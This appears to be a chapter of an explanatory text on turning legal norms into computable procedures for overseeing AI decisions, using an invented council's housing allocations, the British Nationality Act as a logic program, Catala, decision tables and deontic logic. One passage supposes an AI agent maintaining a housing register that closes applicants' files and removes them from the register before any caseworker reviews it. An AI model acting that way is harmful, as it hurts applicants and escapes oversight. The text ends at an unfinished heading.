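# Turning legal and ethical norms into computable procedures for overseeing AI decisions

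## Norms, decisions and computable procedures

A norm is a statement of what people must, may or must not do, or of what counts as what. Statutes consist largely of norms, and codes of ethics and company policies also contain them. Drafters write norms for human readers, who can consider a phrase's purpose when it fits a case badly. But AI systems now make or prepare many of the decisions that norms govern. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives loan approvals, medical diagnoses and content moderation as examples. These are *delegated decisions*, which a person or body leaves wholly or partly to an AI system while remaining responsible for them.

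That responsibility means little without *oversight*, the ability of responsible people to understand, check, stop, correct and answer for the decision. One way to achieve oversight is to use a *computable procedure*, a sequence of steps derived from a norm and precise enough for a computer to carry out and for another party to repeat. To produce one, somebody has to write the norm in a formal language. Both the writing and the result are called *encoding*.

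The idea of turning norms into computable procedures predates the AI systems it now applies to. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed that drafters use symbolic logic to find and remove ambiguities in legal documents, and researchers later wrote whole statutes as logic programs. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lawrence Lessig argued that computer code itself regulates conduct much as law does.

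Harrowmere is an invented English council with 4,000 households on its housing register and a handful of empty flats each week. It has bought a scoring model that the supplier trained on the council's past allocations. The model gives each household a score from 0 to 100, and the software puts scores of 70 or more in band A, scores from 40 up to 70 in band B, and lower scores in band C. When a flat comes free, the software lists the suitable households by band and then by score, and a caseworker makes the offer. Harrowmere would be bound by a real law, section 166A of the Housing Act 1996, headed *Allocation in accordance with allocation scheme*.

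### Duties, permissions and definitions

Section 166A contains most types of norm. It imposes a duty on every housing authority to have an allocation scheme, and the scheme must give "reasonable preference" to five groups, including homeless people, people in overcrowded or insanitary housing, and people who need to move on medical or welfare grounds. Subsection (14) prohibits authorities from allocating housing except in accordance with the scheme. The section also permits the scheme to take into account an applicant's financial resources, any behaviour that affects their suitability as a tenant, and their local connection. A checking program has to treat duties and permissions differently, because a council breaches the section if it ignores a duty but not if it never uses a permission.

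The verb does not always show which type of norm a provision contains. Under subsection (5) the scheme "may" contain certain factors, which is a permission. Under subsection (7) the Secretary of State "may" add to the list of preferred groups or repeal parts of it, which is a power to change the norms themselves. An encoder who labels both as permissions loses this distinction.

Duties, prohibitions and permissions direct conduct, whereas a *constitutive norm* classifies things, in the form "X counts as Y". Section 166A relies on several constitutive norms. For instance, it gives "homeless" the meaning in Part 7 of the same Act and "the regular forces" the meaning in the Armed Forces Act 2006. Constitutive norms turn raw facts into legal statuses, which then trigger duties and permissions. In Wiles's examples, being 18 makes a person an adult, who must pay taxes, and a signed contract makes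 someone an employee, who may enter the office.

Skipping the middle step and writing a definition straight into a duty makes the definition harder to change. Wiles reports an example from a test of the January 2024 version of GPT-4, an old model, though the mistake is a general one. Given the sentence "Every man is obliged to run", the model wrote code that executed but declared anyone whose name was entered to be a man, without checking any fact. With rules written this way, a change in who counts as a man means editing every rule that mentions men. If Parliament changed the meaning of "homeless", Harrowmere would want to edit only one line.

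### Rules and standards

"Over 18" is a precise rule. Two clerks with the same birth certificate will reach the same answer, and so will a computer. Precise rules can still be hard to apply to cases nobody foresaw, a problem legal theorists call open texture. "Reasonable care" is a standard, which means the decider has to weigh the circumstances, and two careful people may weigh them differently. "Reasonable preference" is also a standard, because section 166A gives no number for how much preference is reasonable.

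People who write norms for AI systems face the same choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, says that clear rules are predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot and make the model harder to manipulate. It also says that rules fail to anticipate some situations and do harm when someone follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. The document mostly favours judgment, and keeps firm rules for cases where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

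A council with thousands of applicants cannot compare each one with all the others, so it converts the standard into something it can count. Shelter, the housing charity, describes two usual methods. A points scheme awards points for each category of need, and often for time spent waiting. A banding scheme sorts applicants into a few levels of priority, which is easier to understand and to run. Either can easily be turned into software. The law gains its precision when the standard is converted into points or bands, which councils were already doing on paper before any model was involved.

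The countable version of a norm can be wrong even when every clerk applies it perfectly. WLR Daily's *R (Jakimaviciute) v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (2014) reports that the Court of Appeal ruled that a council's power to decide who qualifies for its housing register is subject to its duty to give certain groups reasonable preference. According to Shelter, a criterion can lawfully exclude some people in these groups, but not most or all of a group. One council broke this rule by excluding all homeless people except those to whom it owed the "main housing duty", which covers people who are eligible, in priority need and homeless through no fault of their own. Software could have applied that scheme without error, and every exclusion of a homeless applicant would still have been based on an unlawful rule.

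For the same reason, a court starts from the legislation rather than the scheme. Another dispute concerned a 12-month wait before accepted homeless applicants could bid for a home. According to the judgment held by The National Archives, the parties agreed that the judge first interprets the legislation and then decides whether the scheme falls within its limits. An encoding of the scheme ranks below the scheme itself.

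### Software, scoring models and agents

Oversight requirements depend on the kind of system making the decision. In fixed-rule software, a person wrote every step, so an overseer can read the rules, try them on test cases and expect the same input to give the same output. Tax software is the standard example of success. Wiles attributes this to inputs that are mostly numbers, legal reasoning that is mostly arithmetic, and evidence that can be traced to source documents. The weak point is data entry. Wiles observes that illegal tax results still happen, but mostly because someone manipulates how real events are translated into accounting categories. If Harrowmere used a simple points calculator, its auditors would spend their time checking the rule table and who entered what data.

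A trained model that scores people has no rule table. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training adjusted to fit past data, and a housing officer can learn nothing from reading them. Suppose that Harrowmere seldom made offers to single people in hostels over the past decade. A model trained on those allocations may well give such people low scores, whatever the scheme prescribes, and no line of code will state that rule. The overseer therefore has to oversee the model from the outside, by testing each score's consequences against an encoded norm, comparing results across groups of applicants, and giving someone the authority to depart from the score.

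An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it. If Harrowmere gave an agent the job of keeping the register up to date, the agent might write to applicants for documents, change records, and close the files of people who did not answer. Somebody who lost their place on the register this way would be harmed before there was any allocation decision for a caseworker to review. Oversight therefore has to cover the agent's individual actions. Engineers use runtime monitors, programs that check each action before or as it takes effect, and somebody must also be able to stop the agent.

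Wiles tests encoded norms for an agent using an invented contract for a robot guard dog, Fluffy. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night, must stay within 200 metres of it, and may use a taser. The encoded contract returns Fluffy's current status under each norm. If Fluffy is 250 metres from the house, for example, it returns a violation. Each evaluation can show which rules applied, the facts used and the conclusion reached. Wiles also has the program treat the taser as unavailable unless a rule permits it. For an agent that might look for loopholes, this default is safer than allowing whatever no rule forbids.

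The program gave the right result in all five scenarios, but Wiles readily admits that it is a toy. Its facts are static snapshots, it has no way to settle a conflict between two duties, and "stop a person" could mean warn, block or tackle. An output of "violation" also has no effect by itself, so some other mechanism has to enforce the conclusion.

Company policies have begun to draw similar distinctions. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes a revised usage policy, effective 12 November 2026. It requires qualified human oversight of decisions that affect people's legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, and disclosure to the people affected. Operators of potentially dangerous autonomous equipment must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment must stay safe if the model disconnects. A housing allocation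 seems to fall under the first set of requirements.

Real systems mix these kinds of decision-maker. Nobody can read Harrowmere's scoring model, so the sensible course is to pass its output through fixed-rule software that anyone with patience can read.

### Near relatives of a computable procedure

Three other things look like computable procedures and do a different job.

One is marked-up legal text. Akoma Ntoso, an international standard since 2018, is a vocabulary of tags for parliamentary, legislative and judicial documents. With such tags, a computer can identify a phrase as paragraph (a) of subsection (3), fetch it, and show that ministers added the preference for injured service personnel on 30 November 2012. This helps an encoder, who needs to know which version of the law was in force. But as Wiles points out, such standards do not define which duties and permissions follow from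 a given set of facts. A computer can hold a perfectly tagged copy of section 166A and still be unable to work out whether a particular applicant gets preference, because that requires an executable rule.

A policy document doesn't affect decisions if nobody executes it. Harrowmere's allocation scheme may clearly state that every homeless applicant gets Band B. But if the software sorts by the model's score and no program or person compares the result with the scheme, that rule has no effect on the list. The gap is easy to miss because the council can produce the document whenever anyone asks. It is also a legal problem because the law prohibits the council from allocating outside the scheme.

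The last is training a model on written principles. Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to generate training conversations and to rank possible responses, and warns that the model's outputs might not always adhere to the text. Guo and Wolfe (2026), of OpenAI, measured a similar gap for their own company's equivalent, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, they put 596 short prompts to six models and had one of the six, GPT-5 Thinking, grade all the answers. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself, and the newest model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%. The prompts were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the models, and the scores are not weighted by importance, so they don't measure failure rates in use. Still, training only makes a model more likely to follow a rule, so someone has to test how often it does, whereas a program that executes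 the rule applies it whenever its conditions hold.

### One norm from statute to audit record

Ms Reid, an invented applicant, lives in a Harrowmere hostel. The council has found that she is homeless but not in priority need, so it does not owe her the main housing duty. The model scores her 31, which puts her in Band C.

Section 166A(3) requires the scheme to "be framed so as to secure that reasonable preference is given to" certain groups, beginning with "people who are homeless (within the meaning of Part 7)". Subsection (4) adds an exception for people who come within the homelessness grounds only because the council had regard to a "restricted person", a term that Part 7 defines by immigration status. Harrowmere's scheme implements the preference through bands, placing anyone in a preferred group in Band A or B. Another council could have chosen points, because subsection (11) lets each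 authority decide the principles of its scheme within the limits of the rest of the section.

The encoded rule might look like this, with *x* standing for any applicant:

```
homeless(x)        if  the Part 7 finding for x is "homeless"
preferred(x)       if  homeless(x) and not restricted(x)
preferred(x)       if  overcrowded(x)
band(x) must be A or B   if  preferred(x)
```

The first line is constitutive, the next two define the preferred group (omitting the other statutory grounds for brevity), and the last is a duty on the council. Writing these lines required a decision about meaning. Subsection (4) requires the council to disregard certain people "for the purposes of subsection (3)", which could mean excluding them from every ground or only from the homelessness grounds. The encoding uses the narrower reading, so people covered by the exception can still get preference for overcrowding.

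The check runs after the model has scored the register and before any list reaches the caseworker. For Ms Reid, `preferred` is true and the proposed band is C, so the check fails. The software holds back the list and passes her case to a caseworker, a step known as *escalation*. The program should also escalate a case if the Part 7 finding is missing, rather than assume a value. The caseworker confirms that the finding is correct, moves Ms Reid to Band B and enters a reason. The model's score still orders the applicants within Band B, and her score of 31 will put her near the bottom. The check has secured the band she is due under the scheme, but people still have to judge whether the preference she gets is reasonable.

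The audit record keeps what another party would need to repeat the step:

```
applicant   20711          time  14 September 2026, 10:42
facts       homeless: yes (entered by caseworker, 2 September)
            restricted: no
model       version 3.2, score 31, proposed band C
rule        scheme para 4.1, encoding version 7, s. 166A(3)(a)
check       failed: preferred applicant below Band B
action      caseworker moved applicant to Band B, reason on file
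```

Suppose instead that the programmer had taken "homeless" to mean "owed the main housing duty", the mistake in the unlawful scheme above. The statutory group also includes people whom the council has found not to be in priority need, as Shelter notes. Under that encoding, Ms Reid would not be preferred, Band C would pass the check, and the record would contain no sign of the error. An auditor who re-ran the check on the stored facts would get the same result. To find the error, somebody would have to compare line one of the encoding with Part 7 of the Act.

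Ms Reid herself may be the one who sets that in motion. Under section 166A(9) she can ask the council to inform her of any decision about the facts of her case that it is likely to take into account, request a review of that decision, and learn the outcome and the grounds. *Allocation schemes*, section 147 of the Localism Act 2011, obliges the council to make sure that applicants know of these rights. (Whether a model's score is itself a "decision about the facts" is not obvious from the wording. A council that wants its scores open to review would do well to put that in its scheme.)

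At Harrowmere, an appeal panel of officers who took no part in the original decision hears the review. The caseworker follows the procedure, entering facts and dealing with escalated cases, but the panel has to start from the statute and the scheme, because running version 7 again would repeat the mistake. If the panel finds for Ms Reid, the council must correct her band and update its software to version 8. It can then run version 8 on the stored records to look for every other hostel resident whom the old definition left in Band C.

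## Writing rules and their exceptions as executable logic

Harrowmere's encoded rule preferred an applicant if `homeless(x) and not restricted(x)`. Here `not restricted(x)` encodes an exception, and exceptions cause much of the difficulty in turning a statute into a program. The encoder has to decide which rule takes precedence when two apply, and what the program should do when nobody has recorded whether an exception applies.

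### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) works through these problems on a real statute. It rewrites much of the British Nationality Act 1981 in a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. The team chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory could run about 150 rules on acquiring British citizenship. The team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules.

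Section 1(1) covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, their father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. As rules:

```
citizen(x)               if  born_in_uk(x) and birth_date(x, d)
                             and d is 1 January 1983 or later
                             and qualifying_parent(x, d)
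qualifying_parent(x, d)  if  parent(p, x) and citizen_on(p, d)
qualifying_parent(x, d)  if  parent(p, x) and settled_on(p, d)
```

Each rule has one conclusion, before the "if", and any number of conditions after it. Logicians call this a Horn clause. The two `qualifying_parent` rules represent the "or" in the section, since satisfying either one is enough. A fact such as `born_in_uk(Peter)` is a rule with no conditions.

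Prolog works backwards from a conclusion, trying to prove each of its conditions with a stored fact, another rule or an answer from the user. In the demonstration, an invented person named Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, and the user wants to know whether he is a citizen on 16 January 1984. Peter needs a qualifying parent, so the program prompts for his father's name, and the user types "William". William was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1), but section 11 gave citizenship to people who already held citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the UK. The user confirms that William met both conditions, so William is a citizen and therefore Peter is too.

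Clara was born in Leeds in June 1983 to two students who were neither British nor settled. She meets the conditions on place and date, but neither `qualifying_parent` rule succeeds for either parent, so she does not qualify for citizenship under section 1(1).

The user can also type "why" when the program prompts for Peter's father, to see the rules that make his father relevant. After the answer, "how" shows the rule the program used and the conditions Peter met, and "how 2" does the same for the second of those conditions. Anyone who disagrees with the result can look for the exact line they disagree with.

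The three rules above are still too simple. Under section 1(3), a UK-born child who is not a citizen under subsections (1) or (2) can register as one if a parent becomes a citizen or settles while the child is a minor. Clara may need that provision one day. To apply it, the program has to record when each person became a citizen and under which subsection, so Sergot and colleagues had to revise their rules for the first two subsections. Later they also had to revise their rule for "parent", because the Act lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, and the program had to determine who counted as a parent on a given date. They call their method trial and error and saw no alternative for existing legislation.

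### Treating what cannot be proved as false

The program has no rule for concluding that somebody is *not* a citizen. It reaches that answer for Clara by trying every rule that could make her a citizen and finding that none applies. This is *negation as failure*, in which `not Q` holds when every attempt to prove Q fails. It relies on the *closed-world assumption* that anything not known to be true is false.

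The assumption suits many exceptions, because it is natural to proceed as if an exception doesn't apply when nobody can show that it does. But it requires a complete set of rules. Part 1 of the Act offers six routes to citizenship: birth, adoption, descent, registration, naturalisation and status when the Act came into force. If an encoder entered only the rules on birth, the program would treat every naturalised citizen as a non-citizen.

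*The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989) describes the problem more generally. When an encoder writes "A if B", negation as failure adds "and only if B", whether or not the legislature meant that. Kowalski proposed allowing negation as failure for a term only when the encoder has declared that the list of ways to satisfy it is complete. Section 37(4) of the Act makes such a declaration by ruling out holding citizenship other than under the Act.

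Missing facts are harder to handle than missing rules. Section 1(2) deals with newborn infants found abandoned in the UK. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law presumes that the infant was born in the UK after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled. Leaving out the part about place and date, a first attempt at encoding it might be:

```
citizen(x)  if  found_abandoned(x)
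                and not no_qualifying_parent(x)
```

This condition contains two negations, a "not" and a "no". If the program treats both as failure to prove, it cannot prove that either parent qualifies, because nobody knows who the parents are. It therefore accepts `no_qualifying_parent` as true, the condition fails, and the infant is not a citizen. As Sergot and colleagues point out, this is the opposite of what the Act intends, since the lack of evidence should have helped the child.

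They fixed this by requiring positive evidence for the inner negation. The program now accepts `no_qualifying_parent` only if somebody has identified both parents and neither was a citizen or settled. If either parent is unknown, the program cannot prove `no_qualifying_parent`, and the infant is a citizen.

New evidence can also overturn the conclusion. If both parents turn up a year later and neither qualified, the program withdraws the child's citizenship. Logicians call such reasoning *nonmonotonic* because adding a fact can remove a conclusion. Sergot and colleagues observed that the drafters did not seem to have anticipated this situation, since the Act has no provision for it.

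Negation as failure would also treat a missing Part 7 finding as a finding that the applicant is not homeless, so Harrowmere's program should escalate such a case. For every fact that may be missing, an encoder has to choose whether the program treats its absence as "no" or escalates the case.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Suppose paragraph 6.2 of Harrowmere's scheme says, "An applicant who refuses an offer receives no further offer for six months, unless they refused it on medical advice, unless the council had agreed to adapt the flat." The rule, its exception, and the exception to that exception form an *exception chain*, which can be written as three *defeasible rules*. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.

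```
r1   refused                                 =>  suspended
r2   refused and medical                     =>  not suspended
r3   refused and medical and adaptation      =>  suspended
priority   r3 over r2, r2 over r1
```

When an applicant has refused on medical advice, r1 and r2 both apply and give opposite answers. The priority line tells the program to follow r2. Seven invented applicants cover the interesting cases, with the program treating missing records as "no":

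| Applicant | Refused? | Medical advice? | Adaptation agreed? | Deciding rule | Suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | no | no | no | none | no |
| Bell | yes | no | no | r1 | yes |
| Costa | yes | yes | no | r2 | no |
| Dunne | yes | yes | yes | r3 | yes |
| Evans | yes | no | yes | r1 | yes |
| Farah | yes | no record | no | r1 | yes |
| Green | yes | yes | no record | r2 | no |

In Evans's case, the agreement to adapt the flat makes no difference because, without medical advice, there is no exception for it to defeat. Farah and Green each have one blank in their file. Farah is suspended because hers is in the field for medical advice, although she may well have a doctor's letter that nobody scanned. Green's blank concerns the council's own promise, so she avoids suspension. Whether a blank helps or harms the applicant depends on its level in the chain, which is easy to overlook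 when designing the data-entry form.

An encoder can also do without priorities by folding each exception into the rule it limits:

```
suspended  if  refused and not excused
excused    if  medical and not adaptation
```

In section 40 of the Nationality Act, subsections (1) and (3) set out when the Secretary of State may deprive somebody of citizenship, and subsection (5) forbids it unless the Secretary of State is satisfied that keeping the person a citizen is not conducive to the public good. Kowalski encoded subsection (5) by adding the public-good test as an extra condition to the rules for (1) and (3). Encoding it as a separate rule could let the program prove both that the Secretary of State may deprive a person of citizenship and that the Secretary of State may not.

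The folded version runs easily but looks less like the Act. It is also laborious to write when an exception limits a term used in many places. Section 50(5) provides that nobody is "ordinarily resident" in the UK while they are there in breach of immigration law. The Act never fully defines the term, so there is no single rule to amend, and the encoder has to find every rule that uses it as a condition. Kowalski notes that this is harder in a long text. If Parliament later changed the exception, somebody would have to find all those rules again.

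### Catala

A statute usually gives the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes several pages later. Programmers tend to do the reverse, testing for special cases first and leaving the general case to catch whatever remains. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present a programming language that keeps the statute's order. The programmer pastes in a paragraph of law and writes its code directly underneath, so that a lawyer can compare the two and a later programmer can see which lines an amendment affects. In a simplified version of the notation, paragraph 6.2 would look like this:

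```
"An applicant who refuses an offer receives no further offer
for six months,"
    label refusal
    definition suspended equals refused

"unless they refused it on medical advice,"
    label advice
    exception refusal
    definition suspended
      under condition refused and medical
      consequence equals false

"unless the council had agreed to adapt the flat."
    exception advice
    definition suspended
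      under condition refused and medical and adaptation
      consequence equals true
```

Catala is built on a version of *default logic*, in which a general rule applies unless one of its exceptions does. Merigoux and colleagues write a definition as ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where the e's are exceptions, j is the general rule's condition and c is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one produces a value, that value is the answer. If none does, the answer is c when j is true and empty when j is false. If two or more produce values, the program stops with an error. An exception can have the same form and contain further exceptions, so they can be nested as deeply as the law requires.

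For Dunne, the innermost exception produces `true`, so the program doesn't use the other two definitions. The last condition repeats `refused and medical` because Catala evaluates the innermost exception first. If the condition were only `adaptation`, the program would suspend an applicant who had refused nothing, just because the council had agreed to adapt a flat for them.

The error for competing exceptions exposes a priority that somebody forgot to state. Merigoux and colleagues give an example from section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude from taxable income up to $250,000 of the gain from selling their home, or $500,000 for certain married couples. If the programmer leaves out the word `exception`, the code runs normally for single people. For a qualifying couple, two limits apply at once and the program stops. Another language might have silently used whichever limit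 came last.

It's less clear that lawyers can check the code. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of section 121, with its Catala version, to 18 law students with no programming experience. They had deliberately swapped "at most" and "at least" in one comparison. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had found the error, so the other five would have approved a wrong program. Merigoux and colleagues call the results very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but admit that the study was not rigorous.

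The team used Catala to encode the whole calculation of French family benefits, which rests on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program took about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Its results matched the official online simulator on the test cases they could compare. The simulator omitted children in the care of social services, so the team read its published source code, part of the OpenFisca project, and found a mistake. Article L755-12 exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap, but the OpenFisca code applied the cap to them. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected it. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which extends Catala with duties and time, places the bug in the benefits agency's production software, but the 2021 account locates it only in the OpenFisca code.

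A larger test came from French housing benefits, which pay about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients, according to Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*. Several articles compare the claimant's age with a fixed number, so the program must calculate age from a date of birth. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, considered people born on 29 February. Someone born on that day in 2004 turned 21 on either 28 February or 1 March 2025, and the choice can decide a claim. Ordinary software makes this choice without warning. Adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2006 in Java's standard date library and 1 March 2006 in Coreutils, a common set of command-line tools.

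Catala now stops with an error in such a case unless the programmer has specified which way to round, ideally with a legal reason. For housing benefits, Monat and colleagues chose to round up while they tried to get an answer from the responsible agencies. They thought it would be better to compute the benefit both ways and give the claimant the more favourable result, in line with how French social security law is generally interpreted.

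As of March 2024, this was the largest Catala program. *Rules, Computation and Politics* explains that the researchers had no access to Cristal, the source code behind the official calculation, so they built a replica of the calculation from the law and from meetings with the ministry staff who write that law. An agency could run such a program without replacing all its software, because the compiler translates Catala into ordinary languages such as C or Python, as *CUTECat* (2024) describes.

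### The same rule as a decision table

Many organisations write their rules as tables instead. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, defines a table format that both people and software can read. Each row gives a combination of inputs and a result, and a dash means that the input doesn't matter. Paragraph 6.2 fits in four rows:

| Refused? | Medical advice? | Adaptation agreed? | Suspended? |
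|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | no |
| yes | no | – | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations. The rows cover four, two, one and one of them, which makes eight, so the table has no gaps or overlaps. A caseworker can find the right row in seconds without knowing any logic. But the table loses the paragraph's structure. The third row doesn't show that it is an exception to the second, or which words of the scheme it came from.

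Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), who work for a company that sells a competing kind of rule engine, report in *Confidently Wrong* that decision trees, a close relative of tables, grow unwieldy as exceptions get deeper. For a single chain of exceptions the problem is mild, since each extra level adds one row to a table. The table grows faster when exceptions sit side by side. Suppose Harrowmere also excused refusals made because of a neighbour's threats, unless the council had offered a flat elsewhere. If only one row may match each case, the table above grows to eight rows, and a third exception of the same shape takes it to 16. Written as defeasible rules, the same two schemes need five and seven rules.

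DMN can avoid this with a setting that applies only the first matching row. The version with two exceptions then needs only four rows: one for applicants who refused nothing, one for each exception, and a last row that suspends everyone else. But the order of the rows now determines their priority, so sorting the table alphabetically will change the rule.

Sergot and colleagues also noted that tables and trees work well for the question their designer had in mind but are not meant for deriving other consequences of the rules. Before a draft rule comes into force, a logic program can sometimes help with a broader question, such as whether the rule would leave some group with no route to citizenship. A table is probably the better choice for a short rule that staff apply every day, but the encoding of a statute with layers of exceptions should keep those exceptions visible.

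### The same facts give the same answer

Whichever form the encoder picks, the program gives the same answer for the same facts, as any fixed-rule software does, and it can list the rules and facts behind that answer. Language models don't guarantee this, and Simpson and colleagues found that some models misapplied three-level chains of exceptions.

But a program can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core step of Catala's compiler preserves the meaning of the code. The proof does not show that the code matches the law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) found that different encodings of the same legal provision disagree on many cases. Some critics also doubt that statutes are logic at all.

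Every one of these programs also assumes that somebody has already classified the facts in legal terms. The nationality program can combine "settled" with other conditions, but somebody first has to establish whether Clara's parents are settled. Paragraph 6.2 needs a yes or no for "medical advice". If Costa's evidence is an email from her physiotherapist, one caseworker may type "yes" and another "no". The program will then give different answers, and its explanation for each will follow correctly from what the caseworker typed.

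Sergot and colleagues had the same problem with phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which the Act leaves undefined. Their simplest solution was to assume that such a condition holds and state that assumption in the answer. The program's answer is then that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and an official has to decide whether he meets that condition.

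## Representing duties, permissions and breaches

The citizenship and benefits programs determine what is true, such as whether Peter is a citizen. Harrowmere's check on Ms Reid concerned which band the council had to give her. Its last line was `band(x) must be A or B if preferred(x)`, and the nationality program's Horn clauses have no equivalent of "must". If the programmer leaves the word out, the program concludes that Ms Reid *is* in Band A or B, while the register has her in Band C. It can stop with a contradiction or overwrite the record, but it cannot report that the council owes her a higher band and hasn't given her one.

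A duty still holds when somebody breaches it. The encoding therefore has to store what ought to be the case separately from what is.

### Operators for duty and permission

*Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, does this by putting an operator in front of a statement. `O A` means that A is obligatory, `P A` that it is permitted, and `F A` that it is forbidden. Two of them can be defined from the first:

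```
F A  =  O not A          A is forbidden if not-A is obligatory
P A  =  not O not A      A is permitted if not-A is not obligatory
```

*Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) explains that if `O A` holds and A is false, the result is a breach, not a contradiction. A program can therefore represent Ms Reid's case by storing both `O (band A or B)` and the fact `band C`.

The oldest version, standard deontic logic, adds principles for deriving one duty from another. Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory. If A is obligatory, and "if A then B" is obligatory, then B is obligatory. Standard deontic logic also holds that no statement can be both obligatory and forbidden.

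### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four ordinary sentences that break the system. They concern a man whose neighbours need help:

```
1   O go                     He ought to go and help them.
2   O (if go then tell)      It ought to be that if he goes, he tells
                             them he is coming.
3   if not go, O not tell    If he does not go, he ought not to tell
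                             them he is coming.
4   not go                   He does not go.
```

5   O tell                   from 1 and 2
6   O not tell               from 3 and 4
7   contradiction            from 5 and 6
```

The English statements make sense together. A man who stays at home has failed his neighbours, and promising to come would make things worse. But when translated into the logic, the statements imply both that he must tell them he is coming and that he must not.

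Rewriting line 2 or line 3 doesn't help, because the rewritten line adds nothing to the other three, whereas in English each of the four sentences gives new information. If line 2 becomes `if go, O tell`, line 4 already makes it true, because classical logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes `O (if not go then not tell)`, it follows from line 1 alone, and so does its opposite, `O (if not go then tell)`.

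The third sentence is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises because another duty has been breached. Such duties are common in law. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, which rules out unlawful disclosures. If a data breach occurs, Article 33(1), as adopted in 2016, requires the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how the data are processed, to notify the supervisory authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The UK kept this article in its own version of the GDPR, so it would apply to Harrowmere.

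Suppose an officer at Harrowmere emails a tenant's medical letter to the wrong landlord, and that council policy tells staff not to report breaches that never happened. The same pattern appears:

```
1   O not disclose                          GDPR
2   O (if not disclose then not notify)     council policy
3   if disclose, O notify                   GDPR, Article 33
4   disclose                                the email

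5   O not notify                            from 1 and 2
6   O notify                                from 3 and 4
```

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) reports an example, run in working software, of four premises that are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. Two are GDPR norms, and one of the other two comes from another regulation. Because anything follows from inconsistent premises, the program could then derive an obligation to kill somebody.

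### Exceptions and remedies in one rule

*Defeasible Deontic Logic*, which Guido Governatori and colleagues have developed for legal reasoning, adds the operators to defeasible rules. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, describe how such a rule can conclude that something is obligatory or permitted, or list several duties in order, joined by the symbol ⊗. The first duty applies at the outset. If the facts show that it has failed, the second takes effect, and so on down the list. For the email, a simplified encoding might be:

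```
r1   personal_data  =>O  not disclose ⊗ notify_within_72h
                         ⊗ notify_late_with_reasons
r2   consent        =>P  disclose
priority   r2 over r1
```

If the tenant had consented, r2 would defeat r1 and there would be no breach. She hadn't, so the disclosure breaches the first duty and the second takes effect. If the council also misses the 72-hour deadline, it still has to notify and must explain the delay, as Article 33(1) requires. Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise, because the policy on false reports becomes a rule with the condition `not disclose`, which can't apply once the disclosure has happened.

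The logic treats each later duty as compensation for the one before. But a prompt notice doesn't legally excuse the disclosure, and the authority may still fine the council. The program must therefore record the first breach as well as the duty that now applies.

*Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses the same structure for a hospital, in a compliance checker called Regorous. A general rule forbids processing personal data. Separate rules, which take priority over the ban, permit it if the patient has consented, a contract requires it or somebody's vital interests are at stake.

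### Deadlines and standing duties

Regorous classifies that ban as a *maintenance obligation*, which must be obeyed the whole time it is in force, so a single lapse is a breach. The duty to notify is an *achievement obligation*, which the council meets by acting once before the deadline.

A program has to test the duty to notify and the duty of confidentiality differently. Suppose Harrowmere became aware of the email at 10:00 on Monday 21 September 2026, so its deadline is 10:00 on Thursday. If the council hasn't sent the notice by Wednesday, it has neither met nor breached the duty, so the program needs a third status, such as "pending". If the notice still hasn't been sent at 10:01 on Thursday, the status changes to "breached" even though nobody has done anything, so the program has to check the clock as well as incoming events. The council breached its duty to keep the tenant's data confidential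 as soon as the email went out, and nothing it does later can undo that breach.

The encoder must also decide whether a missed duty still applies after its deadline. The duty to notify does, but a duty to invite a tenant to a hearing is pointless once the hearing is over.

### The GDPR as input and output

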